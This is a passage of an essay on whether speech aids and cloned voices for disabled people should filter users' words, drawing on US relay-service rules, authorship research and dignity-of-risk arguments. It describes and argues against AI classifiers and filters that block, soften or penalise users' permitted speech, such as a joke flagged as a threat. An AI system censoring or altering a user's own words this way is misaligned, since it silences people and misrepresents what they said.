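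Individual patients open a normal account and then apply through a partner charity, according to *Expanding access* by Gabi Leibowitz, a former speech-language pathologist who runs the programme. She assures users that they will not lose their data if a licence expires, so an expired licence need not destroy the clone. But ElevenLabs seems to have published no separate terms for patients, so the ordinary ones presumably govern what they say. The company has already written separate terms for one group, university teachers, in its *Impact Program for Professors Terms & Conditions*.

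A partner may add its own conditions. The Scott-Morgan Foundation's *Terms of Service* (2024), which cover its free voices for people with ALS, require users to follow ElevenLabs' terms and allow the charity to withdraw access without notice. A user under both sets of terms could lose her voice if either organisation withdrew access.

The ordinary terms fit disabled users badly in smaller ways too. They exclude anyone under 18, which would rule out a teenager with cerebral palsy. They forbid customers to share their login details, but a person who cannot move her hands may need a carer to sign in for her. They also forbid entering "protected health information" without a special agreement. That phrase comes from an American law aimed at hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so the rule probably does not stop a patient from talking about her own bowels, though she might reasonably worry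 that it does.

Under the October policy, government bodies need written approval before they use the company's voices, as does anyone who wants to supply the voices to them. The policy's definition of a government body covers public authorities at every level and partly government-owned organisations that perform public functions. It seems broad enough to include a state school or a National Health Service team that provides communication aids. A patient with a personal account would not need approval. The free programme also invites therapists to apply for their own licences, but it is unclear whether a therapist employed by the health service would need approval as well as a licence.

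Neither the policy nor the terms for customers outside Europe set a deadline for deciding an appeal or guarantee that the voice will keep working in the meantime. The user also has to write the appeal, and at 2 words a minute, a 150-word explanation of why "get your arse in gear" is not a threat would take her an hour and a quarter.

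## Relay operators and the duty to repeat every word

American telephone companies faced a similar problem decades before voice cloning. Since 1993, a nationwide relay service has let people with hearing or speech disabilities make telephone calls through a human operator, called a communications assistant. Federal rules generally require the operator to speak the words that the caller types or signs, even when they are rude, threatening or fraudulent.

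### How a relay call works

In the oldest form of relay, the caller uses a text telephone (TTY), which sends typed text down a phone line. She calls a relay centre and types the number she wants. The operator rings it, reads her typing aloud to whoever answers, and types the replies back to her. In its 2000 order *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services*, the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), compares reaching the operator to hearing a dial tone.

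The FCC now recognises six forms of relay. In the four below, someone or something speaks for the disabled caller. The other two provide captions for people who can talk but have trouble hearing the reply.

| Service | What the disabled caller does | Who speaks to the other person | Payment to the provider per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTY relay | Types on a text telephone | An operator | $9.17 |
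| Speech-to-speech relay | Speaks | An operator trained to understand impaired speech | $10.30 |
| Video relay | Signs on camera | A sign-language interpreter | $4.35 to $8.61 |
| Internet (IP) relay | Types on a phone or computer | An operator or a synthetic voice | $2.27 |

The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), an order from June 2026, sets the payments. The FCC reuses that title for many of its relay decisions. Phone and internet-calling companies pay into a fund that covers the cost, about $1.56 billion for the year to June 2027. Payment by the minute suits slow callers. Someone who types 2 words a minute needs five minutes for a ten-word sentence, and an internet relay provider earns about $11 for that time. Payment by the minute also gave providers a reason to tolerate fraud.

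The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires relay to be "functionally equivalent" to ordinary telephone service for people without hearing or speech disabilities. The FCC treats this as a continuing goal that it must reassess as technology changes. Its current standards, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, require most relay centres to answer 85% of calls within ten seconds. Operators on typed calls must stay for at least ten minutes before handing over to a colleague, and speech-to-speech operators for at least twenty. Operators may not refuse calls or limit their length, except under a prison's general rules for inmates' calls. A telephone company does not end a call because it objects to the conversation, so an equivalent service can't do so either.

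### What the operator may not change

Section 64.604 of Title 47 forbids operators to alter a conversation intentionally and requires them to relay all of it verbatim, unless the user asks for a summary or for interpretation from American Sign Language (ASL). An operator who relays "This bloody hoist is hurting me again" as "The hoist is a little uncomfortable" breaks the rule, even if the change was meant kindly.

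The verbatim duty has one exception, for laws on using telephone facilities for illegal purposes, but the rule does not define when an operator may rely on it. As worded, the exception limits the duty to relay everything but not the ban on altering. On that reading, an operator might lawfully decline to pass on words that would themselves break the law, but could never replace them with milder ones. The rule has no exception for offensive language.

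Relay companies and operators may not disclose what anyone said in any relayed conversation, except as the Communications Act allows, for example under a subpoena. They also may not keep a record of the conversation after the call, even if state or local law would require one. Speech-to-speech operators can carry details over to the next call if the user agrees, so that someone calling several plumbers does not have to explain the leak each time.

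Companies do keep data about each call, including the times, the numbers and the operator's identity, because they need it to claim payment. Police with legal authority could therefore trace a threatening call even though nobody had stored the threat itself. Because their words aren't stored, callers have less reason to censor themselves than Tobias Weinberg had while his app was logging his messages.

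Speech-to-speech operators may also help a call proceed, as long as they do not interfere with the user's independence and the user keeps control of the conversation and does not object. This is the closest that operators come to drafting in relay for spoken or typed English.

### Interpreters and faithful rendering

Video relay can't be verbatim in the same sense. ASL has its own grammar, so the interpreter has to choose the English words and decide how strong they should be. An interpreter might render the same signs, made with an angry face, as "very painful" or "bloody painful". The FCC therefore requires a "qualified interpreter", who can interpret "effectively, accurately, and impartially" and knows any specialised vocabulary the call needs.

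The American interpreting profession's 2005 Code of Professional Conduct tells interpreters to render a message faithfully by "conveying the content and spirit of what is being communicated". They can change the words but must keep their force, so an interpreter who turns an obscene insult into a polite complaint may have kept the content but has lost the spirit. Interpreters in other settings can turn down an assignment they would rather not voice, but video relay interpreters can't, because the ban on refusing calls applies to them too.

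Deaf callers usually cannot hear the interpreter's English words, so it is hard for them to check whether the interpretation is faithful. In January 2026 the FCC asked whether video relay companies should have to caption the interpreter's speech, so that callers could compare it with what they had signed. It also asked whether the captions might confuse people, given the differences between the two languages.

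### Stolen cards and dropped calls

The FCC recognised internet relay in 2002. Callers no longer needed a text telephone, and the operator saw only their typing. The FCC's *Misuse of Internet Protocol (IP) Relay Service* (2014) explains that operators could not readily tell whether the person typing was disabled, or in some cases whether they were in the United States.

Hearing people used the anonymity of internet relay calls to order goods from merchants with fake or stolen card numbers. In 2004, Techdirt's *IP Relay Abuse Out Of Hand* also described people making free calls and children getting operators to read out whatever they typed. It repeated an unattributed suggestion that nearly 90% of internet relay calls involved fraud or scams. An anonymous commenter who claimed to be a relay operator agreed with the figure and complained of having "no choice but to process the call".

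That is poor evidence for an exact share, but the US Justice Department later made a similar allegation. In 2012 it joined a whistleblower's lawsuit against AT&T, alleging that foreign fraudsters placed up to 95% of the company's internet relay calls and that AT&T had billed the relay fund for them. AT&T settled in 2013 for $3.5 million, without a finding of liability.

Some merchants responded by rejecting relay calls, including those from disabled customers. The merchants had even less information for judging a call than the operators did. Shop staff could hang up on a deaf person trying to order a birthday cake as soon as they realised the call came through a relay, before the operator had relayed any of the order.

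In 2006 the FCC asked for comments on two remedies, registering users and changing the rules so that relay companies could screen calls and end the fraudulent ones. The proposed rule change implies that the exception for illegal use did not already give them that power. When the FCC raised the matter again in February 2012, it also asked whether operators should be able to warn the other person of a suspected scam.

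In a reply that March, the National Association of the Deaf and other consumer groups argued that this discretion would give operators a power that nobody has over calls between hearing people. They said that warning the other person would be as bad as ending the call. They wanted the FCC to teach the public about relay fraud instead.

This is an argument about equality, and it would hold even if operators were excellent judges of fraud. When a hearing swindler rings a shop directly, no operator listens in and decides whether to continue. If operators do this on disabled people's calls, the service is not equivalent to ordinary telephony. The association's alternative was weaker, because a shopkeeper who learns that relay calls are often fraudulent may hang up on more of them.

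### Checking callers instead of words

The FCC chose to check who was calling. In June 2008 it required internet relay users to register and take a ten-digit phone number. That December it told relay companies to verify users' names and addresses. The companies could mail a card for the user to return, check identity documents in person or on camera, or follow methods like those banks use. Users also had to certify that they had a disability that required them to use relay.

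Consumer groups feared that genuine users would be cut off during the change, so the FCC told companies to connect new registrants at once, before verifying them. These "guest users" received temporary numbers that worked until the company accepted or rejected their details. According to the order in the Federal Register (2012), some companies took so long to verify users that unverified ones stayed on the system for extended periods and called repeatedly.

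The order ended guest access from 25 July 2012, except for 911 calls. Consumer groups did not oppose this, but they asked for a 72-hour limit on verification. The FCC refused because it considered thorough checks more important than a deadline. It also expected companies to verify users quickly, since they could no longer handle a new user's non-emergency calls until the checks were done.

Abuse continued through 911 calls, which unverified users could still make. In 2014 Sprint, a relay provider, told the FCC that false emergency calls had increased over the past year. Some had sent armed police teams to the homes of innocent people, a practice called swatting. Sprint found that a very high percentage of the false calls came from unregistered users, many of whom hid their identity behind anonymising servers. That April, the FCC suspended unverified users' access to 911 for a year while it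 considered a permanent rule.

The FCC reasoned that new registrants were unlikely to rely on relay in an emergency, since people tend to call for help the way they usually make calls. It cited a 2011 survey in which 83% of respondents said being able to reach 911 with the device they used every day was very important. But someone who has just lost their speech may not have another way to call. The National Association of the Deaf had told the FCC about several car accidents in which a deaf or hard of hearing person could reach 911 only through internet relay, though it did not say whether any of those callers were new users.

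The people who lost access were all new users. They would have included people who had recently become disabled, young people opening a first account, and probably some with no fixed address where a company could post a card. Nobody seems to have counted them. The Federal Register order refers to "a small number of new legitimate users", an estimate based on the time since registration began and on one company's statement that the vast majority of genuine users had already registered.

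### Whether it worked

There also seems to be no published count of fraudulent calls before and after the 2012 order. Swatting provides some indirect evidence that verification worked, because unverified users abused 911 when it was the only number they could still call. But people could have been swatting through relay before then, and a determined fraudster might have passed the checks.

Total call volumes would not settle the question, since honest users could have moved to texting or video relay over the same period. Those volumes are also hard to find. The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), an August order about an obsolete text format, reports that 87 minutes of calls made up about 0.01% of all TTY relay over three months in 2022. That implies roughly 870,000 minutes in total, but the figure does not cover internet relay, where the fraud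 was.

The FCC appears never to have adopted the screening proposal. A June 2026 copy of the rule still forbids operators from refusing calls and gives them no power to judge what callers say. In January 2026, the FCC proposed closing the docket in which it had last asked about screening.

Verification also weakens the case for screening, because screening makes more mistakes as fraud becomes rarer. Suppose that operators could recognise 90% of fraudulent calls but would also end 5% of genuine ones. For every 1,000 calls, the results would be:

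| Share of calls that are fraudulent | Fraudulent calls ended | Genuine calls ended | Share of ended calls that were genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 5 | under 1% |
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | about 85% |

The error rates are invented. At the level of fraud that Techdirt reported, even a fairly careless operator would nearly always be right to end a suspicious call. Once verification had kept most fraudulent callers out, the same operator would mostly be hanging up on disabled people. Verification has to come first for other reasons, such as protecting the fund, and after that screening would do too little good to justify the harm.

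### When software replaces the operator

In late 2024 the FCC certified two companies, InnoCaption and Nagish, to run internet relay without operators. A synthetic voice reads out what the caller types, and a speech recogniser turns the reply into text. An automated relay call therefore uses much the same technology as the voice clone Joyce Esser used to tell her husband to get his arse in gear. T-Mobile still offers internet relay with a human operator.

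The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (FCC 26-4), a proposal adopted on 29 January 2026, asks how to regulate these services. Accessibility groups had raised concerns about how well the services performed in real calls. The FCC asks how to measure the accuracy, clarity, naturalness and delay of synthetic speech. It also asks whether the speech recogniser should have to be more accurate than one used for captioning calls, because people who use captions can often hear some of the speech. Companies that performed badly might have to submit an improvement plan or lose payment. The FCC also asks whether every service should have to offer a human operator, whom callers could use if a machine would not say a particular word.

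The proposal hardly mentions the verbatim duty. One footnote records InnoCaption's statement that its system produces speech "verbatim", and another cites the ban on intentional alteration in connection with captions for video relay. None of the proposal's questions is about content filters. An accuracy test could reveal a filter only if the test sentences contained words that a filter might catch. For example, a system could read "Please confirm my appointment" perfectly and still omit "bloody" from a complaint about a hoist.

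The existing rule also fits automated relay badly. Its confidentiality requirement applies to both relay companies and operators, but its verbatim requirement mentions only operators, and an automated service has none. To be certified, companies must show the FCC how they will meet its minimum standards, so the FCC could probably hold them to the verbatim requirement too. Naming companies in that requirement would remove the doubt.

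The word "intentionally" also makes it unclear whether the rule covers default settings. Suppose a relay company used Microsoft's speech recogniser and left its profanity filter on the default setting, so that the deaf caller read asterisks whenever the other person swore. The company could say that it never decided to alter anything, while the caller could reply that leaving the filter on was a decision. There is no evidence that either certified company masks words.

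The FCC's *Internet-based Telecommunications Relay Service Modernization* (2026), the official summary of the proposal, appeared on 17 March. The Southeast ADA Center's *FCC Seeks Comments on Internet-Based TRS Modernization* (2026) gives 16 April as the deadline for comments and 18 May for replies. The FCC does not seem to have issued a final rule on these questions by early December. In its June order, it extended the payment formula for internet relay to June 2027, unless it acts sooner.

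In a companion proposal, *Analog Telecommunications Relay Service Modernization*, the FCC asks about phasing out the requirement that states provide TTY relay and about recognising internet-based speech-to-speech relay. If the FCC goes ahead with both proposals and automated services keep growing, fewer calls will go through the operators named in the verbatim rule.

### How far the comparison holds

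A relay operator who reads typing aloud adds nothing to it, so the job is close to voicing a user's text but much less like drafting a message. A video interpreter is a better model for drafting, because the interpreter also chooses the wording and has to keep the force of the original. But an interpreter starts from a complete message in another language, while a drafting tool may have only a few words, such as "hoist hurting".

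Operators also have more context for judging a message than a classifier that receives one sentence on a server. They follow both sides of the conversation and, on speech-to-speech calls, hear the user's tone, yet the FCC does not let them decide what is fit to say. This comparison does not prove that classifiers should have no role, because the FCC's rule is based more on equal treatment than on doubts about operators' judgment. For the same reason, better classifiers would not by themselves resolve the National Association of the Deaf's objection.

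Public money makes the duty easier to impose. Relay companies accept the FCC's standards in return for payment by the minute, whereas ElevenLabs gives disabled users free licences and could end the programme if the obligations became too costly. But public funding does not guarantee that companies will stay. The FCC's *Misuse of Internet Protocol (IP) Relay Service* (2013), a guide to the 2012 order, notes that one of the four internet relay providers had already left the market, but gives no reason.

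Scale is a more serious difference. A human operator handles one call at a time, so a fraudster who wants to make 1,000 calls at once needs 1,000 operators, but might need only one account with a cloud voice service. Voice companies therefore have a reason to watch for mass calling that traditional relay centres never had. But this is a poor reason to screen the woman with the hoist, who also has just one slow conversation at a time.

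Relay operators also speak in their own voices. A fraudster could use an operator to order a laptop with a stolen card, but not to convince a mother that she was talking to her daughter. A voice clone can convince her, so a company that supplies clones has to check whose voice it is copying as well as who is typing.

Human relay operators have to say offensive words themselves. Children have tricked them into reading out obscenities, and on a genuine call an operator may have to voice an abusive quarrel between two strangers. The FCC's rule put the disabled caller's freedom to speak ahead of the operator's wish not to say such things. A synthetic voice removes this burden, so a company that uses one has less reason to refuse to repeat a user's words.

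## Should a person's own words ever be filtered?

The National Association of the Deaf opposed screening relay calls because nobody screens calls between hearing people. The same argument from equal treatment applies to speaking aids. It has four premises:

1. Nobody screens what people say by mouth before they say it, though they may have to answer for it afterwards.
2. A speaking aid does the work of a mouth.
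3. The words it speaks are the user's own.
4. Disability gives no reason to control a person's speech more strictly.

If all four claims are true, nobody should screen the words a disabled person speaks through a machine. The claims are easier to defend when the machine voices text the user has typed than when it drafts text for her.

### Speaking first and answering later

Law and custom restrict speech. Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, takes two examples from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, libel law and the rules against heckling in a debate. Hart thought both protect something more valuable than the speech they forbid.

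Unlike rules against heckling and libel, a filter takes away the speaker's choice to break the rule and accept the consequences. The chair throws a heckler out after he has heckled, and even a court order against repeating a libel only threatens a penalty. Breaking a rule is sometimes right, as when a nurse breaks a confidentiality agreement to warn that a patient is in danger.

Speaking people do face filters when they publish. A social network may block a post before anyone sees it, and a live radio show may run a few seconds late so that a producer can bleep out swearing. But people who are filtered in these ways can still say the same thing to a friend. The first premise therefore applies only to conversation, in person or by phone. An AAC user who uploads a video has no better claim than anyone else to be exempt from the site's filters.

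Equal treatment also means that users answer for what they say. If a woman threatens her neighbour through a speech device, the police can treat it as a threat. A teacher can tell off a child who swears through one. But Autism NZ's *Augmentative and alternative communication* (2025) advises adults never to take the device away, even from a child who is using it to yell or swear, because "their device is their voice". By the same reasoning, an account ban like Joyce Esser's is the wrong kind of penalty, since courts fine people for libel and jail them for threats but don't take away their ability to speak.

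An argument from equality would also allow equally bad treatment. If phone companies began using AI to cut off suspicious calls from everyone, it would give AAC users no grounds for an exemption. They would also have to argue that a mistake harms them more, because a speaking caller can redial and rephrase in a few seconds and a slow typist can't.

### What a company can object to

Unlike a natural voice, a cloned voice may run on a company's servers, and the company may not want to transmit speech it finds wrong. Suppose a man with motor neuron disease uses his cloned voice to tell his daughter not to marry someone of another race. The engineers who built the voice might be appalled to have helped.

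Their discomfort is real, but it is a weak reason to block the sentence. The daughter will not mistake her father's prejudice for the company's opinion. Wheelchair makers don't stop customers from going to racist rallies. Unlike a wheelchair maker, a cloud company performs a service every time the man speaks, but so does a phone company, and even human relay operators are not allowed to refuse calls.

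A company can still choose not to enter this business, or tell customers in advance what its system will not say. A warning is fairer than a surprise ban, but it doesn't help much if every other supplier's voice sounds robotic or if the customer already depends on this company's voice.

Recordings are a more serious worry, because software can save a synthetic sentence as a clean sound file. A user could spend five minutes typing a ten-word lie, then play it on a thousand phone calls. But speaking people can record themselves too, so the ability to save a file is not alone a reason to treat users of synthetic speech differently.

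Checking who is speaking and watching for mass calling is again a better remedy than screening a sentence that only the people in the room will hear. A company could apply different rules to sentences the app plays aloud and sentences it exports as files. Someone could get around this by holding a phone up to the device, but they could do the same to a person who is speaking.

The comparison with a mouth has critics within AAC too. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, object to designs that treat the device as the only channel for messages. AAC users also communicate with gestures, facial expressions and whatever speech they have, and their partners help work out what they mean, so a filter rarely silences anyone completely. But a user who can show a carer that the hoist hurts by grimacing can't use a grimace to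 tell a doctor that it has hurt every morning since the carers changed the sling.

### The lesson of facilitated communication

The claim that the words are the user's own is easier to defend when she has typed them than when software has written them. AAC has an unhappy precedent for the second case in facilitated communication, in which a facilitator holds a disabled person's hand over a keyboard or letter board and supposedly helps them point to letters. Families saw people who had never spoken produce fluent sentences.

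Researchers tested the technique by controlling what each person knew. In a typical test, the disabled person sees a picture of a key while the facilitator sees one of a cup, and neither knows what the other has seen. If the typed answer is "cup", it came from the facilitator. Griffiths and colleagues report that messages in blinded tests came overwhelmingly from facilitators. The International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication is among the bodies that advise against or prohibit the technique.

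The paper argues that some uses of language models would repeat the mistake, and gives two demonstrations. In the first, ChatGPT replies to a conversation partner with no input from any user. It sympathises about the rain and says that a pub crawl with a quiz sounds great. In the second, someone tells ChatGPT that the user is a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel comics, McDonald's and Manchester City, then types "next" to get each new remark. ChatGPT chats about superheroes and football. A real woman might hold all of those opinions, or a relative might have guessed them.

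Griffiths and colleagues do not say that every AAC device with a language model works like this. They ask who creates the intent behind a message and who generates its content. A woman who types "hoist hurting" has created the intent behind her message, but the woman from Mansfield may not have created the intent behind hers.

A literate user can also read a draft and refuse it, while a person whose hand the facilitator is moving has no way to reject a letter. Researchers could check whether a user has that control with a version of the old test. They would show her a picture that neither the software nor any helper has seen, then ask her to tell someone about it. If the final message describes the picture, the content must have come from her, whatever software arranged the sentence.

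Doubt about whether words are the person's own is a weak reason to filter their content. ChatGPT's remarks about rain and pubs were polite, so a filter would have passed them all. If a care home's manager fills in a resident's profile and the system generates "I'm happy living here" from it, that sentence could do more harm than a swear word.

Doubts about who wrote a message also harm people who do write their own. Zisk and Niemeijer separate actual inauthenticity, where the software misrepresents the user, from presumed inauthenticity, where listeners wrongly assume that it has. AAC users faced that assumption before language models existed. Zisk and Niemeijer cite Holyfield and Williams's 2025 article *Predictive Text: Who Controls the Conversation?* for this concern about undue judgment. An AAC user who sends an email polished by ChatGPT may find that people doubt whether she had anything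 to say, while a speaking manager who does the same may meet only mild disapproval.

### How much of the sentence she supplies

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, offer a way to put a number on authorship. They first measure how surprising the finished text *y* would be if the model had written it with no human input. This is its self-information, *I*(*y*) = −log₂ *p*(*y*), in bits. They then measure how surprising it still is once the model has the person's input *x*, which they write as *I*(*y* | *x*). The difference is the information that the person supplied, and their share is

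φ = [*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y* | *x*)] / *I*(*y*).

"This bloody hoist is hurting me again" has 37 characters, counting spaces. Gaines and Vertanen's model averaged 1.2 bits per character, so the sentence contains about 44 bits of information. If the woman spells it out, she supplies all 44 bits, and nothing is left for the model to predict.

Now suppose the software listens to the carer and offers four complete replies, one of which is this sentence. Picking it takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the same as answering two yes-or-no questions, and the model supplies the other 42 bits.

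Typing keywords falls between the two. If "hoist hurting" raises the model's chance of writing her exact sentence to about one in 1,000, about 10 bits of surprise remain, so the keywords supplied 34. Choosing the best of four drafts adds at most 2 more bits.

| What the woman does | Bits she supplies | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| Spells the whole sentence | 44 | 100% |
| Types "hoist hurting" and picks one of four drafts | up to 36 | up to 82% |
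| Picks one of four replies without typing anything | 2 | under 5% |
| Lets the software reply by itself | 0 | 0% |

The one-in-1,000 chance is invented, but the table shows that two keywords can determine most of a short sentence, which is why "AI-assisted" is too broad a label.

The measure roughly matches people's judgment. Xie and colleagues had annotators compare 1,500 pairs of texts and say which text in each pair contained more human contribution. The annotators agreed with the measure about 96% of the time, though the team had left out pairs with nearly equal scores. In two examples from real chatbot conversations, a request to rewrite some text scored 93% and a request for creative writing scored 16%, as expected.

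But tone barely affects the measure. When the team told the model to write news articles in a formal, informal, storytelling or neutral style, the scores hardly changed. That is useful for detecting who supplied the facts. But if software replaced "bloody" with "rather annoying" in the complete sentence written by the woman with the hoist, the measure could still attribute most of the result to her, even though she might feel that the software had removed the only word that mattered.

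Xie and colleagues' measure can also give too little credit for a choice. If a helper asks a woman "Did he hit you?" and she nods, she has supplied one bit of information. If her device then says "He hit me on Tuesday in the bathroom", most of the information came from elsewhere, and a court should want to know where. Yet her nod decided whether there was an accusation at all. Xie and colleagues warn that their measure is not a judgment about authorship.

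### Making a draft one's own

People often take responsibility for words they did not write. A president who reads out a speechwriter's promise has made that promise, and voters blame the president if it isn't kept. Langton's paper mentions an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, a line in a will that reads "I give and bequeath my watch to my brother". A solicitor may have written the whole will, and the client supplies almost no information by signing it, but the brother gets the watch because the client meant what the will says.

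The words are the client's because she understood them, could have refused them and accepted the consequences. An AAC user can adopt a draft under the same conditions. Griffiths and colleagues accept something close to this when they distinguish a user who understands a message and consciously chooses it from one who doesn't know what the system is saying.

A president has days to send a speech back, though, while an AAC user may have a few seconds before the conversation moves on. If she accepts a draft because correcting it would take four minutes, she has only weakly endorsed it. She may stand by the complaint it makes but not the wording. Filters make this worse because when the software has removed the blunt version, her choice of the mild one shows little about what she wanted to say.

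Children raise a different problem, because a child who is still learning language may not have a finished thought for the software to express. Griffiths and colleagues describe a therapist helping a child tell the story behind a photograph. The therapist asks how the child felt, who the story is about, and who else is in the picture, and the child answers "nervous", "me", and "Mom". A language model could immediately turn "nervous" and "Mom" into a fluent paragraph. Griffiths and colleagues warn that the child might then miss the chance to work out what she thinks.

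AAC users who have written about drafting disagree about it. Gavin Clifton, an author with a speech impairment, defends it in Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn't Wait* (2026). He uses a tool that turns a few keywords into casual banter. He tells people who fear that it makes him less authentic that building each sentence letter by letter while the jokes moved on "wasn't the authentic me", because it hid his timing, which he considers part of his personality. He wants to choose his own pace, and he also enjoys writing songs with a group that works very slowly and uses no generative AI.

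*What I Think about When I Type about Talking* (2025) reports its lead author's reflections on a prototype that her team built. She sometimes uses AAC herself, and she prefers a tool that suggests only sentences its user has already spoken. If she once typed "I went home last night in a taxi", she can select the first five words and add a new ending about the cat bringing home a bird. Using the prototype was the first time she felt she was communicating "with my voice, not with someone else's text". Picking an old sentence takes only a few bits of information, but she supplied the rest when she first wrote it. The tool can't suggest anything she has never said, and the paper calls for proper user tests.

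In *Techno-ethics, AI and AAC*, Moulam (2026), who uses AAC, fears that software which predicts whole replies will give some users answers they would not have chosen. She also worries about companies replacing a language model made for AAC users with a general one, which would leave users to spell out more of what they want to say.

Clifton's argument and the taxi example both suggest that authenticity depends more on control over the result than on who typed each letter. Moulam worries about people with less of that control. None of this is a call for companies to decide what a competent adult may say.

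### Protection and the dignity of risk

One argument for filters is that disabled people may need more protection than others, and filters provide some of it. The classic reply is *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972), whose title uses a term that was standard then and is offensive now. Robert Perske, who ran an association for disabled children in Omaha and had toured services in Denmark and Sweden, argued that removing every danger from people's lives damages their dignity and development, and makes others think less of them.

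In one of his examples, members of a youth club in Stockholm travelled to an unfamiliar part of the city and had to find their own way home. In another, a 19-year-old with Down's syndrome worked a punch press that could have crushed his hand. In another workshop, deaf men with intellectual disabilities ran heavy lathes. They couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, so the foreman taught them to watch for it.

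One of his complaints is close to the equal-treatment argument. When a small group of disabled people moved into an ordinary two-storey house, some local governments demanded an outside fire escape, special exits and special wiring. A professional with a family of the same size could move into the same house without these changes. A company applies a similar double standard if it screens a disabled customer's conversation when nobody screens her neighbour's.

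The fire escape also shows the limits of the argument, because someone who cannot get downstairs quickly may need one. Perske wanted people to have a "fair and prudent share" of risk that suited their abilities, which leaves room for some extra precautions. His evidence was slight. He gives no accident figures, and he is guessing when he suggests that the workers stayed safe because their foremen expected them to. The punch press workers also risked mainly their own hands, while speech can hurt other people.

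AAC users are more likely than other people to select a word by accident, to have someone else take over their device, or to depend on a person who mistreats them. There is no reason to think they are more likely to threaten or defraud people, and slow typing makes most verbal abuse harder. A content filter is poorly suited to all the risks that disability increases. For example, it would block an obscenity selected by accident but would not stop an accidental "yes" to an operation.

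Filtering can increase the danger to disabled people by removing the words they need to report abuse. Bob Williams (2025), in *AAC and technology*, writes that many people who need AAC still lack an effective, language-based system and endure extreme isolation and violence. If people are vulnerable partly because they can't make themselves heard, taking away more words is unlikely to protect them.

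Supported decision-making offers a better model. A helper explains the options and checks that the person has understood them, but the person makes the decision, whereas under guardianship someone else makes it. Perske's foreman did something similar when he taught deaf workers to watch the lathe instead of banning them from it. Garland-Thomson (2022), in *What Du Bois and I Know about Dignity of Risk*, reads the "risk" in Perske's essay as the exercise of autonomy.

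For speech, support might mean that a therapist warns a user that a joke could offend her boss, and the user still chooses to tell it. Or the user might set her device to ask for confirmation before it speaks each sentence. If each selection takes 6 seconds, confirming adds little to a sentence that took five minutes to type, but it doubles the time for a one-button "Stop!", so she would probably want an exception for that.

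The hardest case is someone who does not understand the effect of a phrase, such as a man with a severe intellectual disability who keeps making sexual remarks to strangers through his device. He should be compared with a man who has the same disability and makes the same remarks by mouth. That man's supporters could not mute him, but they would distract him, apologise for him and try to teach him when such talk is acceptable. The device user's supporters can do the same, and strangers need no more protection from a synthetic voice than from a natural one.

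Moulam does want companies to safeguard "vulnerable" users, but mainly from the companies' own products. She asks, "What can be more harmful than being silenced?" about voices that need a subscription or an internet connection. The other dangers she lists are unwanted predictions and consent buttons that someone might press by mistake.

### Blocked, altered and disbelieved

Austin's account of speech helps to explain what silencing does. He distinguished three acts that a person can perform by speaking. The locutionary act is uttering words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what she does in uttering them, such as complaining, promising or refusing. The perlocutionary act is any effect she has on the listener. When the woman says "This bloody hoist is hurting me again", she utters a sentence, makes a complaint and may get the carer to stop.

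When a filter blocks an AAC user's sentence, she cannot get her words out. Most philosophical writing on silence assumes that people can. Langton, for example, compares bans, which punish people for speaking, with cases where people speak but their words do not count. A blocked AAC user has a more basic problem, closer to having a hand over her mouth. The warning Esser received was a ban in Langton's sense, since she could still type the same joke but risked losing her voice for it.

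Altering a person's words may be worse than blocking them, because it leaves the person with a false statement rather than no statement. Suppose a woman types that the hoist hurts, and the device says "The hoist is a little uncomfortable." Her carer hears a mild remark and reasonably carries on. If she later says that the hoist hurt her that morning, he can honestly answer that she never complained of pain. She may not even know that her words were changed if she can't hear well or is watching the keyboard instead of the text.

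In a third case the device speaks her exact words, but the carer assumes that she hit the wrong buttons or that the AI made them up. In 1993 Langton called a related failure "illocutionary disablement", in which the speaker says the right words but they do not count as the act she intended. Langton's examples include a black South African trying to vote under apartheid and a wife refusing sex when the law did not recognise that she could refuse her husband. Their words failed because the rules denied them the power to do these things. An AAC user's complaint can fail in a similar way if the people around her don't accept that the device's words are hers.

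Ordinary disbelief is different. If the carer knows that the woman is complaining but thinks she is exaggerating, the woman has still made her complaint, but it has not worked, as happens to speaking patients every day. The boundary is disputed, though the woman is left hanging in the hoist whichever view is right. Some philosophers hold that a refusal is still a refusal even if the listener fails to recognise it, and Langton says that her own account of the social rules behind everyday communication is unfinished.

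Removing filters would stop devices from blocking or altering users' words, but listeners could still doubt those words. AI drafting may increase that doubt, as when Weinberg's friend no longer knew whether Weinberg or the AI was talking. Filters increase it too, because listeners who know that a device sometimes softens its user's words have a reason to doubt every sentence it speaks. A device that always speaks typed text exactly as written removes that reason, which could matter a great deal to a witness in court.

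### Voicing and drafting

The argument succeeds for voicing a user's words in conversation. When a user has chosen the exact words and the listener is in the room or on the phone, the company should not screen them for offensiveness, and her disability is no reason to do so. The company can still verify whose voice it is copying, apply its usual rules to exported recordings and mass calls, and help the police trace a real threat. The argument does not oblige anyone to provide a free voice.

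The argument from equal treatment applies less to drafting, because a drafting tool is comparable to the chatbot that a speaking person might ask for help with a letter, not to a mouth. That chatbot refuses some requests too, and a human speechwriter can turn down a job. So a company that refuses to write a racist joke for anyone is not treating AAC users unequally, at least in form.

However, the same refusal does far more harm to people who rely on AI to speak. If a chatbot won't write a joke, a speaking person can tell a different one, but a user who types 2 words a minute may drop out of the conversation. The four premises do not settle whether equal rules are fair when their effects are so unequal, or how much a company should filter for a child or for someone who cannot check what the model has written.

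There are limits on what a drafting tool may do with the words a user has given it. If she enters "bloody hoist hurting" and the model drops "bloody", it is editing her words rather than declining to help. A draft she has read and accepted is also hers, and the device is only voicing it. A company might reasonably refuse to suggest an insult, but if she types the insult herself, the device should speak it.

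## What disability and communications law requires

Suppose the woman with the hoist speaks in a cloned voice that runs on a company's servers. She tells her carer, "Drop me again and I'll run you over with this wheelchair," and they both laugh. The company's classifier scores the sentence as a threat, and the company suspends her account. Whether she can force the company to restore her voice depends largely on where she lives. No court seems to have decided a case like hers, so the likely answers come from statutes and cases about other services, such as cash machines and buses.

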